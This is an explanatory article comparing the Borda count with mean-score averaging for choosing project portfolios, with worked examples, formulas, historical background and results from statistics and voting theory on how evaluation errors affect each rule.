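# Borda counts and mean scores for choosing projects: which rule finds the most valuable ones

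## What are the two rules, and what counts as choosing well?

A group with a limited budget often has to pick a few projects from a longer list. Innovation boards do this with proposals from a company's staff, foundations do it with grant applications, and some cities let residents do it with part of the public budget. Members rarely agree on what each project is worth, and they can't look up the answer because the benefits lie years ahead. So the group needs an aggregation rule, a fixed procedure that turns its members' opinions into one selection.

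Two of the simplest rules start from the same scores. The mean-score rule averages each project's scores and funds the projects with the highest averages. The Borda rule, or Borda count, first turns each member's scores into a ranking, then gives each project points for its place in each ranking and funds the projects with the most points. It is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval engineer.

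An evaluator is any person or group that assesses the projects. A project's true value is the long-term benefit it would deliver, and its perceived value is one evaluator's estimate of that benefit. The portfolio is the set of projects the group selects, and portfolio value is the sum of their true values.

### A case with four projects

Suppose three evaluators must choose among projects A, B, C and D. All four cost the same and there is money for two. Each evaluator estimates the long-term benefit of every project in millions of euros.

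| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 7 | 8.00 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.67 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 5 | 5.33 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 20 | 9.00 |

Under the mean-score rule, the group averages the three scores in each row. D comes first with 9.00 and A second with 8.00, so the portfolio is D and A.

For the Borda rule, the group reads down each column instead. Evaluator 1 ranks the projects A, B, C, D, so they get 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. Evaluator 2 ranks them B, A, C, D, and evaluator 3 ranks them D, A, B, C.

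| Project | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 | Evaluator 3 | Borda points | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 1.67 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 2.00 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3.33 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |

Now A and B get the funding. Both rules fund A, but they choose different second projects, only because evaluator 3 gave D a 20.

Neither table shows which portfolio is better. If the true values are 8 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D, evaluator 3 made a large mistake, and the Borda portfolio is worth 16 while the mean-score portfolio is worth 12. If D is instead worth 15, evaluator 3 noticed something the other two missed, and the mean-score portfolio is worth 23 while the Borda portfolio is still worth 16. A single case can favour either rule, so researchers compare the rules over many simulated cases in which they set the true values themselves.

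Böttcher and Klingebiel (2024), in *Organizational Selection of Innovation*, measure performance by portfolio value, averaged over such cases. They point out that choosing a portfolio differs from approving projects one at a time. A project may be well worth its cost and still not deserve the money, because a better one is on the same list. The order of the funded projects doesn't affect this measure, so a group that ranks its best project second and its second-best first loses nothing if it funds both. Confusing two nearly equal projects at the edge of the budget loses little value, while leaving out a very good project or funding a poor one loses more.

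### The formulas

Let there be N evaluators and n projects, of which the group can fund m. Write vᵢⱼ for the value of project i as evaluator j perceives it, and rᵢⱼ for the place of project i in that evaluator's ranking, with 1 for the best. The sign Σⱼ means "add up over all evaluators". Then:

Mean score of project i = (1/N) × Σⱼ vᵢⱼ

Borda points of project i = Σⱼ (n − rᵢⱼ)

Böttcher and Klingebiel define the two rules this way, and so does *A knapsack for collective decision-making* (Ge, Böttcher and colleagues, 2024), which applies them to public projects. The 2024 paper ranks projects by value per unit of cost, which gives the same order as ranking by value when all costs are equal. Under either rule, the group funds the m projects with the highest totals.

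The second formula has a simpler form. Adding n once for each of the N evaluators gives N × n, and adding up the ranks gives N times the average rank. Therefore:

Borda points of project i = N × (n − average rank of project i)

For project A this is 3 × (4 − 1.67), or 7. Borda points are a linear function of average rank, so sorting projects by points is the same as sorting them by average rank, best first. The Borda count therefore uses an average just as the mean score rule does, but of ranks instead of scores.

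A project in place r on one evaluator's list has n − r projects below it, so its Borda points from that evaluator equal the number of projects it beats on that list. Its total is the number of pairwise comparisons it wins across all evaluators. For example, two evaluators rank project A above B, all three rank it above C, and two rank it above D, so A's total is 7. This total counts each evaluator's ranking of each pair separately, rather than counting the projects that a majority ranks below A.

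In *On elections by ballot*, Borda proved this equivalence with an election among three candidates and 21 voters. Eight voters put A first, seven put B first and six put C first, but the 13 who did not put A first all put A last. Borda gave 3, 2 and 1 points for the three places, which came to 37 for A, 42 for B and 47 for C. Counting pairwise votes instead gave 16, 21 and 26. Each pairwise total is 21 lower because Borda's scale gave one point per voter even for last place. The order and the gaps are the same, so A finishes last by both counts despite having the most first-place votes.

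The example also shows why it does not matter whether last place earns 0 points or 1. Borda allowed any scale a, a + b, a + 2b and so on, with a positive step b, provided that the scale is the same for every voter and that every voter ranks every candidate. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, describes the rule as giving equal weight to every comparison. A project's points therefore depend on what else is on the list, including projects with no chance of funding, whereas its mean score does not, as long as evaluators score each project on its own merits.

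Either rule can leave two projects tied when there is money for only one. If evaluator 3 had given D a 16 instead of a 20, B and D would have tied for second place with totals of 23. Böttcher and Klingebiel break such ties at random. The Borda rule also needs a convention for when an evaluator gives two projects the same score. A common one is to split the points equally. If evaluator 3 had scored A and B equally, each would have received 1.5 points, instead of 2 for second place and 1 for third. Each project then gets half a point for each tied comparison, so the links to average rank and pairwise wins still hold. Panels that score in whole numbers from 1 to 5 will have ties like this very often, but they practically never occur in the simulations because the perceived values there are continuous.

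### Where the rules come from

The Borda count is about three centuries older than Borda. Nicholas of Cusa, a church lawyer and later a cardinal, proposed it in 1433–34 at the Council of Basel as a way to elect the German king. Each of the seven prince-electors would get one slip of paper per candidate, mark a 1 for the least suitable, a 2 for the next, and so on, and drop the slips into a sack for a teller to add up. Hägele and Pukelsheim (2004), in *Die Wahlsysteme des Nicolaus Cusanus*, know of no earlier source for adding up ranks. The Catalan writer Ramon Llull had described an election system in 1299, but it was a knockout tournament between pairs of candidates. Cusa added a precaution that could have spoiled the result, which was that an elector who was himself a candidate got no slip with his own name. In their chapter of *The Church, the Councils, & Reform* (2008), edited by Christianson,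 Izbicki and Bellitto, Hägele and Pukelsheim calculate that with ten candidates, an elector whom all six colleagues placed first would get 60 points and lose to a unanimous second choice with 63. They find no sign that Borda copied the method. He presented it to the French Academy of Sciences in 1770, and his memoir appeared in print in 1784. It ends by remarking that societies and companies deciding between proposals are in effect holding an election, so the same rules apply to them. According to Barnett, in *The French Connection*, the memoir was then essentially forgotten until the twentieth century. Averaging scores has no comparable inventor. In elections it is called score voting, and Albert Heckscher argued for a version of it in an 1892 dissertation, with each voter giving every option a number between −1 and +1.

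### What ranking discards and what it caps

Turning scores into ranks discards the size of the gaps between them. Evaluator 1 put A one million euros ahead of B and B three million ahead of C, but both gaps are one point on the Borda scale. Evaluator 3 gave D a 20, but any score above 7 would have put D first on that list and produced the same Borda points. Under the mean-score rule, the group funds A and B if Evaluator 3's score for D is below 16, and A and D if it is above 16.

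Borda argued that ranks should be equally spaced because a voter who only lists three names in order gives no reason to place the second closer to the first than to the third. This reasoning fits a ballot that asks only for an order. But an evaluator who has written down 9, 8, 5 and 4 has also reported the gaps, so the case for ranking must instead be that those gaps are too unreliable to be worth using.

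Scores may well be wrong, and the Borda rule limits how much one evaluator's error can affect the result. One evaluator can put at most n − 1 Borda points between two projects, which is 3 points in the four-project example, however far apart the scores are. Böttcher and Klingebiel illustrate the effect with three projects whose true values are 3, 2 and 1, and enough money to fund one. Two evaluators overrate the best project, at 7.1 and 4.4, and the third badly underrates it, at −11.7, so its mean score is −0.07. All three correctly score the second-best project at 2.0, and it wins under the mean-score rule. Under the Borda rule, the best project wins by 4 points to 3 because two evaluators rank it first. Böttcher and Klingebiel chose this case to show the mechanism, so it doesn't indicate how often this happens.

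The Borda count caps each evaluator's influence but does not eliminate it. With three evaluators, each still controls a third of the points that a project can earn. In the four-project case, D finishes ahead of C by 3 points to 2, although two of the three evaluators prefer C. With money for three projects, the Borda portfolio would have included D rather than C because of one evaluator's opinion.

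A scale with fixed ends also caps extreme scores. If the evaluators had scored the projects from 0 to 10 and left their other scores unchanged, evaluator 3 could have given D at most 10. D's mean would then have been 5.67, and both rules would have selected A and B. The rules differ most when scores are open-ended estimates of quantities such as money, lives or tonnes of carbon.

### Why evaluators disagree

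So far the three evaluators have been estimating the same quantity, and at least some of them got it wrong. But their numbers might also differ because a project affects people differently. Ge and colleagues give the example of a large renewable-energy plant, which may destroy a site sacred to one community, or drive away the tourists that community depends on, while bringing jobs to another. The two communities would rate the plant differently even if both understood its consequences perfectly.

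In both situations one can write an evaluator's figure as the project's true value plus a deviation, but the deviation means something different in each. If it is an error, the group wants to remove it, and the best portfolio is the one with the greatest true value. If it is a real gain or loss to that evaluator, the group has nothing to correct and has to decide what it means by "best".

Choosing well can mean choosing the portfolio with the greatest total benefit, counting every community equally. The mean-score rule then finds the best portfolio, as long as the communities report honestly and in comparable units, because a project's mean score is its total benefit divided by the number of communities. Ge and colleagues describe a version in which some groups' gains exactly offset other groups' losses, so the deviations cancel in the average and leave the project's true value. In this situation,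 capping a large score would discard a real benefit.

If the first table shows what each project would bring to each of three communities, A and D together bring 51 million euros, and A and B bring 47 million. The three communities would get 13, 11 and 27 million from A and D, and 17, 17 and 13 million from A and B. Two of the three do better with A and B, and the worst-off community gets 13 million instead of 11. A group that cares about how benefits are spread could reasonably prefer A and B, the Borda portfolio. Ge and colleagues give a related reason for calling the Borda count a consensus-based method: its winner may be acceptable to many groups without being the first choice of most. These are reasons of fairness or acceptability for choosing the Borda portfolio, even though it brings less in total.

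Real disagreements usually mix the two, and you can't tell from a wide spread of scores how much of each is present. Evaluator 3's score of 20 might be a mistake, or it might reflect knowledge the others lack or a factory that would open in evaluator 3's own district. Asking evaluator 3 is often the quickest way to find out.

Most of the evidence on which rule secures more value concerns evaluators' errors. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, evaluators disagree only because they misjudge a common value, and their errors grow the further a project is from their expertise. Ge and colleagues describe both kinds of deviation and note that a realistic model would include both, but they simulate only errors. These results apply most directly to a panel of experts estimating the same outcome, and much less to districts competing for the same budget.

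## How does error in the evaluations affect each rule?

Suppose every score is the project's true value plus a random error. The errors average zero, so no evaluator is systematically generous or harsh, and knowing one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's. The errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) unless stated otherwise. An evaluator's perception error on a project is the standard deviation of this random error, which measures its typical size. With a perception error of 1, about two-thirds of scores fall within 1 of the true value.

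### Two projects and three evaluators

With two projects, each evaluator gives one Borda point to the project they prefer and none to the other, so the Borda rule is a majority vote. Suppose one project is worth 1 more than the other, there is money for only one, and three evaluators each have a perception error of 1 on both projects.

Under the mean-score rule, the errors partly cancel. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) of a mean of three scores is a third of the variance of one score, so it is 1/3 for each project. The gap between the two means then has a variance of 2/3, or a standard deviation of 0.816, around the true gap of 1. The group chooses wrongly only if error pushes that gap below zero, which is 1/0.816 = 1.22 standard deviations below its centre. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a normal variable falls no more than z standard deviations above its centre.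 Then:

Chance that the mean-score rule is right = Φ(1.22) = 0.89

Ge and colleagues derive the general formula, which allows a different perception error σᵢⱼ for each project i and evaluator j. If the true values differ by d:

Chance that the mean-score rule is right = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²)), where sᵢ = (1/N) × √(Σⱼ σᵢⱼ²)

For the majority vote, start with one evaluator. The gap between that evaluator's two scores has a variance of 2, so the evaluator prefers the better project with probability p = Φ(1/1.414) = 0.760. The majority is right if all three evaluators are right or if exactly two are:

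Chance that the Borda rule is right = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 0.439 + 0.416 = 0.86

The mean does slightly better because it takes into account how strongly each evaluator prefers one project to another. If two evaluators narrowly prefer the worse project and the third strongly prefers the better one, the mean usually picks the better project, while a majority vote picks the worse one.

Both figures depend on how large the errors are relative to the gap, so they aren't forecasts for real panels. Ge and colleagues average the formula over projects on which perception errors range from 0 to 5, again with a true gap of 1. One evaluator then finds the better project 63% of the time, compared with 70% for the mean of three equally expert evaluators and 78% for the mean of seven.

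The comparison changes when one evaluator is much less accurate than the others. Suppose the first two have perception errors of 0.5 and the third has an error of 8. Each project's mean score then has a variance of (0.25 + 0.25 + 64)/9 = 7.17, nearly all of it from the third evaluator. The gap between the two projects' means has a standard deviation of √14.33 = 3.79, so the mean-score rule chooses the more valuable project with probability Φ(1/3.79) = 0.60.

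In the majority vote, the two accurate evaluators are each right with probability Φ(1/0.707) = 0.921, and the third with probability Φ(1/11.3) = 0.535. The majority is right if both accurate evaluators are right, or if they split and the third casts the deciding vote correctly:

0.921² + 2 × 0.921 × 0.079 × 0.535 = 0.849 + 0.078 = 0.93

The third evaluator is close to tossing a coin, but under the Borda rule the toss matters only when the other two disagree. Under the mean-score rule it affects every decision. The third evaluator doesn't have to be this bad for the Borda rule to win:

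| Third evaluator's perception error | Mean-score rule is right | Borda rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 98% |
| 1 | 96% | 96% |
| 2 | 84% | 94% |
| 4 | 70% | 93% |
| 8 | 60% | 93% |

The two rules perform equally well when the third evaluator's error is about twice that of the others. In the last row, a group that knew which evaluator was weak could do better than either rule by averaging the other two scores. It would then be right 98% of the time.

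### Longer lists

A ranking of two projects shows only which one is ahead. In a longer list, ranks also give some information about how far apart projects are in value, because projects that are far apart usually have others between them. The Borda rule should therefore lose less information as the list grows.

Statisticians worked out how much less while studying a different problem. In 1937 the economist Milton Friedman published a test of whether several treatments differ, using only the ranks that each observer gives them. Friedman's test uses each treatment's sum of ranks, which carries the same information as its Borda points. The standard alternative, the F-test, uses the mean scores. The relative efficiency of the two tests is the ratio of the numbers of observers they need to be equally reliable. If it is 0.87, the F-test with 87 observers is as reliable as Friedman's test with 100.

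For normal errors of equal size, van Elteren and Noether (1959), in *The asymptotic efficiency of the χ²-test for a balanced incomplete block design*, found:

Relative efficiency of rank sums = (3/π) × n/(n + 1)

This gives 0.64 for two projects, 0.80 for five, 0.87 for ten and just under 0.95 for a hundred. The value never exceeds 3/π, or about 0.955, so using ranks loses about a twentieth of the information even when the list is very long.

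The formula follows from comparing two projects whose true values differ by a small amount d, in a list where all n projects are nearly equal:

1. An evaluator prefers the better of the two with a probability of about ½ + d × ∫f². Here f is the probability density of the errors, and the integral of its square is larger when errors cluster more tightly. Jan and Shieh (2025), in *An improved nonparametric test and sample size procedures*, give its value as 1/(2√π), or 0.28, for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1.
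2. A project's Borda points are its wins over the other n − 1 projects. Adding up the small advantage in each comparison, the better project can expect n × d × ∫f² more points from each evaluator.
3. When the projects are nearly equal, the difference between two projects' points has a variance of n(n + 1)/6 for each evaluator. The difference between their scores has an expected value of d and a variance of 2σ², where σ is the perception error.
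4. Reliability depends on the square of the expected difference divided by its variance. Dividing this quantity for ranks by the same quantity for scores gives 12 × n/(n + 1) × (σ × ∫f²)². With normal errors, (σ × ∫f²)² is 1/(4π), which leads to the formula above.

This result applies only to large panels and small true differences. In small panels, ranks can do better than the formula implies. In the first two-project example, the mean would need the equivalent of only 2.24 evaluators to match a majority vote of three, so the vote is about 75% as efficient as the mean, rather than 64%. Van Elteren and Noether knew of this pattern for two treatments and suggested treating their figures as minimum values.

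The efficiency figures assume that differences between projects are small. Jan and Shieh tested a standard formula that makes the same assumption, which predicts the power of Friedman's test (the chance that it detects a real difference). In simulations with three and five treatments, where the formula predicted a power of about 90%, it overestimated the power by up to 7 percentage points for normal errors and up to 69 points for strongly skewed ones. The efficiency figures are therefore a better guide to a list of similar projects than to one with a few outstanding candidates. They also concern tests that detect differences anywhere in the list, whereas a group choosing a portfolio mainly needs to judge the projects near the budget cutoff correctly.

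Ranks also perform poorly on short lists in simulations. *A comparison of the F-test, Friedman's test, and several aligned rank tests* (O'Gorman, 2001) tried nine error distributions and found that Friedman's test had low power with six or fewer treatments. It was compared with aligned rank tests, which subtract each observer's average from that observer's scores and then rank all the results together, so they keep more information about the distances between scores.

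### Large errors and uneven panels

Normally distributed errors favour the mean because they are rarely far from zero. Some other error distributions have heavier tails, so very large errors are more common. The general formula in step 4 also applies to these, as long as all evaluators' errors follow the same distribution.

Part of that formula, 12 × (σ × ∫f²)², is already familiar to statisticians as the efficiency of the Wilcoxon test. This test ranks two groups of measurements together and compares the ranks. Breheny, in lecture notes on nonparametric statistics, lists its efficiency for several distributions. Multiplying by n/(n + 1) gives the figures for rank sums:

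| Distribution of errors | Two projects | Ten projects | A hundred projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Uniform (all errors within a range equally likely) | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Double exponential (sharp peak, heavier tails) | 1.00 | 1.36 | 1.49 |
| Cauchy (extremely heavy tails) | infinite | infinite | infinite |

With double exponential errors and ten projects, the mean-score rule needs 136 evaluators to match the Borda count with 100. Cauchy errors are an extreme case, with tails so heavy that the average of any number of errors is as erratic as a single error. Adding evaluators therefore doesn't improve the mean-score rule, but it still improves the Borda count, because ranks limit the effect of each error.

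The possible losses from ranking are much smaller. *The Efficiency of Some Nonparametric Competitors of the t-Test* (Hodges and Lehmann, 1956) proved that the Wilcoxon test's efficiency is at least 0.864 for any distribution. The corresponding minimum for rank sums is 0.79 with ten projects and 0.86 with a hundred. If the list is long, the projects are similar, and everyone judges them about equally well, a group using ranks risks wasting about a seventh of its evaluators' effort but gains protection against very large mistakes.

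An uneven panel has much the same effect as heavy tails, even if each member's errors are normal. Van Elteren and Noether also give a formula for the power of Friedman's test when observers have different error distributions. Combined with the variance of a mean, it implies that the efficiency for normal errors must be multiplied by:

(average of σ² over the evaluators) × (average of 1/σ over the evaluators)²

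This factor is 1 if all perception errors are equal and larger otherwise. In a large panel, two-thirds of the members might have the same perception error and the rest a larger one. Ranks then become more efficient than means once the larger error is about 2.3 times the smaller if there are two projects, 1.6 times if there are ten and 1.3 times if there are a hundred. Differences in skill of that size seem likely on most panels that mix specialists with generalists. With ten projects and errors of 0.5 and 8, as in the earlier example, mean scores need about 35 times as many evaluators as ranks do.

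### The winner's curse

Projects also differ in how hard they are to judge. A new kind of battery is harder to assess than a second branch of a successful shop. This difference matters because a group funds the projects with the highest scores, and a high score is partly due to luck. Among projects of similar value, the one that comes first is usually one that the evaluators overrated. Auction theorists call a similar effect the winner's curse, because the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize the most.

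Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The optimizer's curse*, show that a chosen option is worth less on average than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. In their simplest example, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is too high by 0.85 on average. With ten such options the figure is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51.

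Smith and Winkler found in a simulation that the disappointment shrinks when the true values are further apart, since the best option then tends to win on its true value rather than through error. In 2007 they replaced some of the figures after finding an error in the simulation model, but the pattern remained.

If all projects are equally hard to judge, the one with the highest mean score is still the best guess, even though its score is probably too high and the group will probably be disappointed. The group chooses less well when some projects are harder to judge than others, because the harder ones get more extreme scores in both directions and so take more than their share of places at the top.

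In one example, the true values of a very long list of projects run evenly from −5 to 5. Three evaluators judge nearly all of them perfectly, including project X, which is worth 4. Project Y is worth 0, but it is so unfamiliar that each evaluator's perception error on it has a standard deviation of 5. Under the mean-score rule, Y ranks above X if the average of the three errors exceeds 4. That average has a standard deviation of 5/√3 = 2.89, so Y has an 8% chance of ranking above X.

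Under the Borda rule, X beats 90% of the list in every ranking, so Y has to beat more than 90% on average to finish ahead. Even two first places aren't enough if the third evaluator puts Y outside the top 30%. The combinations of ranks that put Y ahead have a total probability of 3%. If the list contained 20 projects like Y, an average of 1.7 would finish ahead of X on mean scores, but only 0.5 under the Borda rule.

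The Borda rule caps the effect of extreme scores, so several evaluators must overrate a project for it to be chosen by mistake. With a single evaluator, the cap has no effect and the two rules always choose the same portfolio. The cap also limits high scores that a project deserves. If Y is really worth 5, which makes it the best project on the list, it finishes ahead of X 64% of the time under the mean-score rule but only 34% under the Borda rule.

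In effect, the Borda rule penalises promising projects that are hard to judge. This is often sensible, because only a tenth of the projects on this list are worth more than X, so an unfamiliar project with a very high score is more likely to be a mediocre one that the evaluators overrated. In one version of Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulation, all three evaluators have the same expertise, so errors vary only from project to project. The Borda rule still funds the best project more often, in 63% of cases against 58% for the mean score.

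### Shrinking uncertain scores

A more exact remedy is to correct each score for its uncertainty before comparing projects. A statistician would calculate the posterior mean, which is the expected true value of a project given both its scores and what the group knows about the list as a whole. If true values are normally distributed with an average of μ and a variance of V, and N evaluators all have a perception error of σ on the project, then:

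Posterior mean = μ + w × (mean score − μ), where w = V / (V + σ²/N)

The weight w lies between 0 and 1. When scores are precise, w is close to 1 and the posterior mean is nearly the same as the mean score. When scores are unreliable, the formula shrinks the mean score towards the average of the list.

In the earlier example with project Y, we can approximate the list with a normal distribution that has the same average, 0, and variance, 8.3. With three evaluators, σ²/N is 25/3, which is also 8.3, so w is ½ and Y's mean score of 6 becomes a posterior mean of 3. Project X has no error to correct and stays at 4, so the group funds X. If 12 evaluators gave Y the same mean score, w would be 0.8, the posterior mean would be 4.8, and the group would fund Y.

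Funding the projects with the highest posterior means is the benchmark for both rules. When all projects cost the same, it gives the greatest expected portfolio value, because a portfolio's expected value is the sum of its projects' expected values. This holds only if the group has the right figures for the average, the spread and the errors. If all evaluators have the same perception error on every project, w is the same throughout the list and shrinking doesn't change the order. The mean-score rule then already gives the best choices, although the winners' scores are still too high as estimates of the value they will deliver.

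If evaluators differ in accuracy, the posterior mean also weights each score in proportion to 1/σ². In the example with perception errors of 0.5, 0.5 and 8, this weighting almost eliminates the third evaluator's influence and leads to the right choice 98% of the time.

The difficulty is knowing the perception errors. The spread of a project's scores provides an estimate, but a very imprecise one when there are only three scores. If three evaluators have the same perception error, a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. One solution is to also use the scores of the other projects on the list. According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and an article that appeared a year later both use hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which can estimate the average and spread of the true values from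 the scores.

The Borda rule needs none of these figures, so it can serve as a rough substitute for shrinkage when nobody knows them. But as more evaluators score a project, σ²/N falls, w approaches 1, and the posterior mean gives the scores more weight, while the Borda rule's cap on each ranking stays the same.

### When more evaluators make the Borda rule worse

Suppose there is money for one of ten projects. Project A is worth 3, but every evaluator has a perception error of 10 on it. Project B is worth 2, the other eight are worth 0, and everyone judges these nine perfectly.

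As Jan and Shieh's formula for expected ranks implies, a project's expected Borda points from one evaluator are the sum of its chances of beating each rival. Project A beats B if its error is above −1, which has a probability of Φ(0.1) = 0.54. It beats each of the eight worthless projects if its error is above −3, which has a probability of Φ(0.3) = 0.618. Project B always beats those eight, and beats A the rest of the time. Therefore:

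Expected points for A = 0.54 + 8 × 0.618 = 5.5

Expected points for B = 8 + 0.46 = 8.5

With more evaluators, the average points get closer to these figures, so the Borda rule becomes increasingly likely to choose B. The mean score for A also gets closer to 3, so the mean-score rule becomes increasingly likely to choose A.

| Number of evaluators | Mean-score rule chooses A | Borda rule chooses A |
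|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 57% | 23% |
| 5 | 59% | 9% |
| 11 | 63% | 1% |
| 100 | 84% | 0% |

This happens because A gains and loses points unevenly. In 54% of rankings, A comes first and B second, which puts A one point ahead. In 38%, A comes last and B first, which puts A nine points behind. Under the mean-score rule, a few very high scores for A would make up for this, but the Borda rule caps the points that each of those scores can earn.

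The eight worthless projects turn the result against A. Without them, the Borda rule would be a majority vote between A and B, and A would win more reliably as the panel grew. A group can therefore reduce the problem by removing hopeless projects before anyone ranks the rest. A larger budget also helps, because with money for two projects, a large panel would fund both A and B. Each of the other eight has an expected score of only 3.9 points.

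Such failures occur only when some projects are harder to judge than others. If each evaluator is equally accurate on every project, the better of two projects is more likely to be ranked above any given rival, so it gets more points on average. With enough evaluators, the Borda rule then finds the true order, even if some evaluators are much more accurate than others. When difficulty varies, the mean-score rule should gain on the Borda rule as panels grow. In Böttcher and Klingebiel's simulations, it overtakes the Borda rule at about ten evaluators.

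That advantage depends on errors being independent. Evaluators who read the same optimistic proposal are likely to make similar mistakes, and averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares. If the correlation between any two evaluators' errors on project A were 0.25, the standard deviation of A's mean score would be at least 5, half that of a single evaluator's score, however many people the group asked. The mean-score rule would then choose A at most 58% of the time.

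## What does voting theory prove about the Borda count?

Voting theorists mostly study rankings with no scores behind them. Much of their work assumes that the projects have a correct order and that each evaluator's ranking is an imperfect attempt to report it. Other work assumes that people gain different amounts from each project, and measures how much total benefit a group can lose by asking only for ranks.

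### Condorcet's model

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and contemporary of Borda, published the first model that assumes the projects have a correct order. Each evaluator compares every pair of projects and gets each comparison right with the same probability p, which is more than one half, independently of the other comparisons. If an evaluator's answers form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, the evaluator compares all the pairs again. Statisticians now call this the Mallows model.

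To judge whether a possible order is the true one, count how many of the evaluators' pairwise judgements it contradicts, and call this number d. If all orders were equally likely to begin with, then:

Probability that an order is the true one ∝ γᵈ, where γ = (1 − p)/p

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". With p = 0.6, γ is 2/3, so each extra contradiction makes an order a third less likely. The most probable order is the one with the fewest contradictions, and the Kemeny rule chooses that order.

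Condorcet also argued that a project that beats every other by a majority (the Condorcet winner) is the most likely to be best. But Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, showed that the Borda winner is sometimes the better choice.

Suppose three evaluators rank three projects A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Project A beats each of the others by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But B has 7 Borda points, A has 6 and C has 2. The six possible orders contradict different numbers of judgements:

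| Possible true order | Judgements it contradicts |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 4 |
| A, C, B | 9 |
| B, A, C | 5 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, A, B | 10 |
| C, B, A | 11 |

The probability that A is best is therefore proportional to γ⁴ + γ⁹, and for B it is γ⁵ + γ⁶. The answer depends on how reliable the evaluators are:

| p | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 0.70 | 62% | 37% | 1% |

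A and B are equally likely to be best when p is about 0.594. Above that, A is more likely to be best because it heads the single most probable order, which outweighs the rest. When p is close to one half, each contradiction makes little difference, so the total number of contradictions across all the orders that a project heads matters more. These totals are 13 for A, 11 for B and 21 for C, or 25 minus twice each project's Borda points. Procaccia, Reddi and Shah (2012), in *A Maximum Likelihood Approach For Selecting Sets of Alternatives*, prove that for any number of projects, the total falls as Borda points rise. The Borda winner therefore has the lowest total and is the best guess when p is near one half.

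How close p has to be to 0.5 depends on the size of the panel. If 50 evaluators voted in the same proportions, A would be the better choice once p exceeded 0.51. In this model, the case for Borda over majority comparisons is strongest for small panels of unreliable evaluators. The choice between A and B matters only if there is money for just one of them.

### Does the model fit project evaluation?

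Condorcet's model assumes that every comparison is equally hard. An evaluator who scores projects with some error, as in the previous section, finds some comparisons much easier than others. With a perception error of 1, the evaluator correctly orders two projects 56% of the time if their true values differ by 0.2, and 98% of the time if they differ by 3. Mistakes about pairs aren't independent either, because an evaluator who badly overrates one project will wrongly place it above many others.

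The model also assumes that all evaluators are equally accurate, which rules out panels that mix specialists with generalists, and that they make their mistakes independently. Procaccia, Shah and Sodomka, in *Ranked Voting on Social Networks*, call independence unrealistic when voters influence one another, as colleagues on a panel usually do.

Finally, the model does not account for how much the projects differ in value. A p near one half can mean that the projects are nearly equal, or that the evaluators are poor judges of projects that differ greatly. Young's result favours Borda in both cases, but a wrong choice can lose much portfolio value only in the second.

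### Other patterns of error

A voting rule is a maximum-likelihood estimator if it always picks the outcome that makes the observed votes most probable. Kemeny's rule has this property for complete orders in Condorcet's model. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (2012, first presented in 2005), Conitzer and Sandholm started with familiar voting rules and looked for a pattern of errors that would make each one a maximum-likelihood estimator.

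In their model for the Borda count, an evaluator is most likely to put the best project first, and each lower position is half as likely as the one above it. With four projects, the chances are 53%, 27%, 13% and 7%. Multiplying the chances for the positions that evaluators gave a project yields a number proportional to 2 raised to the project's Borda points, so the project with the most points is the most likely to be best. Unlike Young's result, this holds for panels of any size and doesn't require p to be near one half.

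But the model is also odd because, once the best project's place in an evaluator's ranking is set, all orders of the other projects are equally likely. The evaluator is therefore as likely to rank the worst project above the second-best as below it. Conitzer and Sandholm also give a version in which all the projects have a true order and better ones tend to rank higher.

The same method works for every scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives fixed points for each place. Plurality, which counts only first places, is the best estimator if evaluators tend to put the best project first and are otherwise equally likely to put it in any other place. The theorem therefore helps a group choose a scoring rule by showing which pattern of evaluators' mistakes makes each rule the best estimator, but it doesn't favour Borda over the others.

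Some rules are not maximum-likelihood estimators for any pattern of errors that are independent and follow the same distribution. If two panels separately choose the same project, a maximum-likelihood estimator must also choose it when the panels combine their votes. Borda meets this condition because a project with the most points in each panel also has the most points in total. The Bucklin rule does not. It counts how many evaluators rank each project first, then how many rank it in their top two, and so on, until a project is counted by more than half of them. Conitzer and Sandholm give an example in which panels of three and four each put A first under this rule, but the combined panel of seven puts B first.

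### How many rankings does a group need?

Another way to compare rules is to count the rankings each one needs to recover the whole true order. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) do this for the Mallows model in *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?* and prove that the Kemeny rule needs the fewest. For Kemeny and a family of related rules based on majority comparisons, the number grows with the logarithm of the number of projects, which is the slowest growth any rule can achieve. Doubling the list therefore adds only a fixed number of rankings.

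For the Borda count, they prove that a number of evaluators proportional to n² × ln(n/ε) is enough, where n is the number of projects and ε is the acceptable chance of error. Doubling n slightly more than quadruples this number. It is an upper limit, and probably a loose one, because the proof allows for a project landing anywhere on an evaluator's list, while in the Mallows model projects seldom land far from their true places. Among scoring rules that give fewer points for each lower place, Borda has the lowest limit of this kind because its points are evenly spaced.

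Plurality does far worse. With p = 0.6, their formula implies that it needs at least 185 rankings for a 75% chance of recovering the order of 20 projects, and at least 614,000 for 40 projects. The worst projects are hard to order by plurality because almost nobody ranks them first. These figures exaggerate plurality's disadvantage for choosing a portfolio, since a group doing that doesn't need to know which project is worst.

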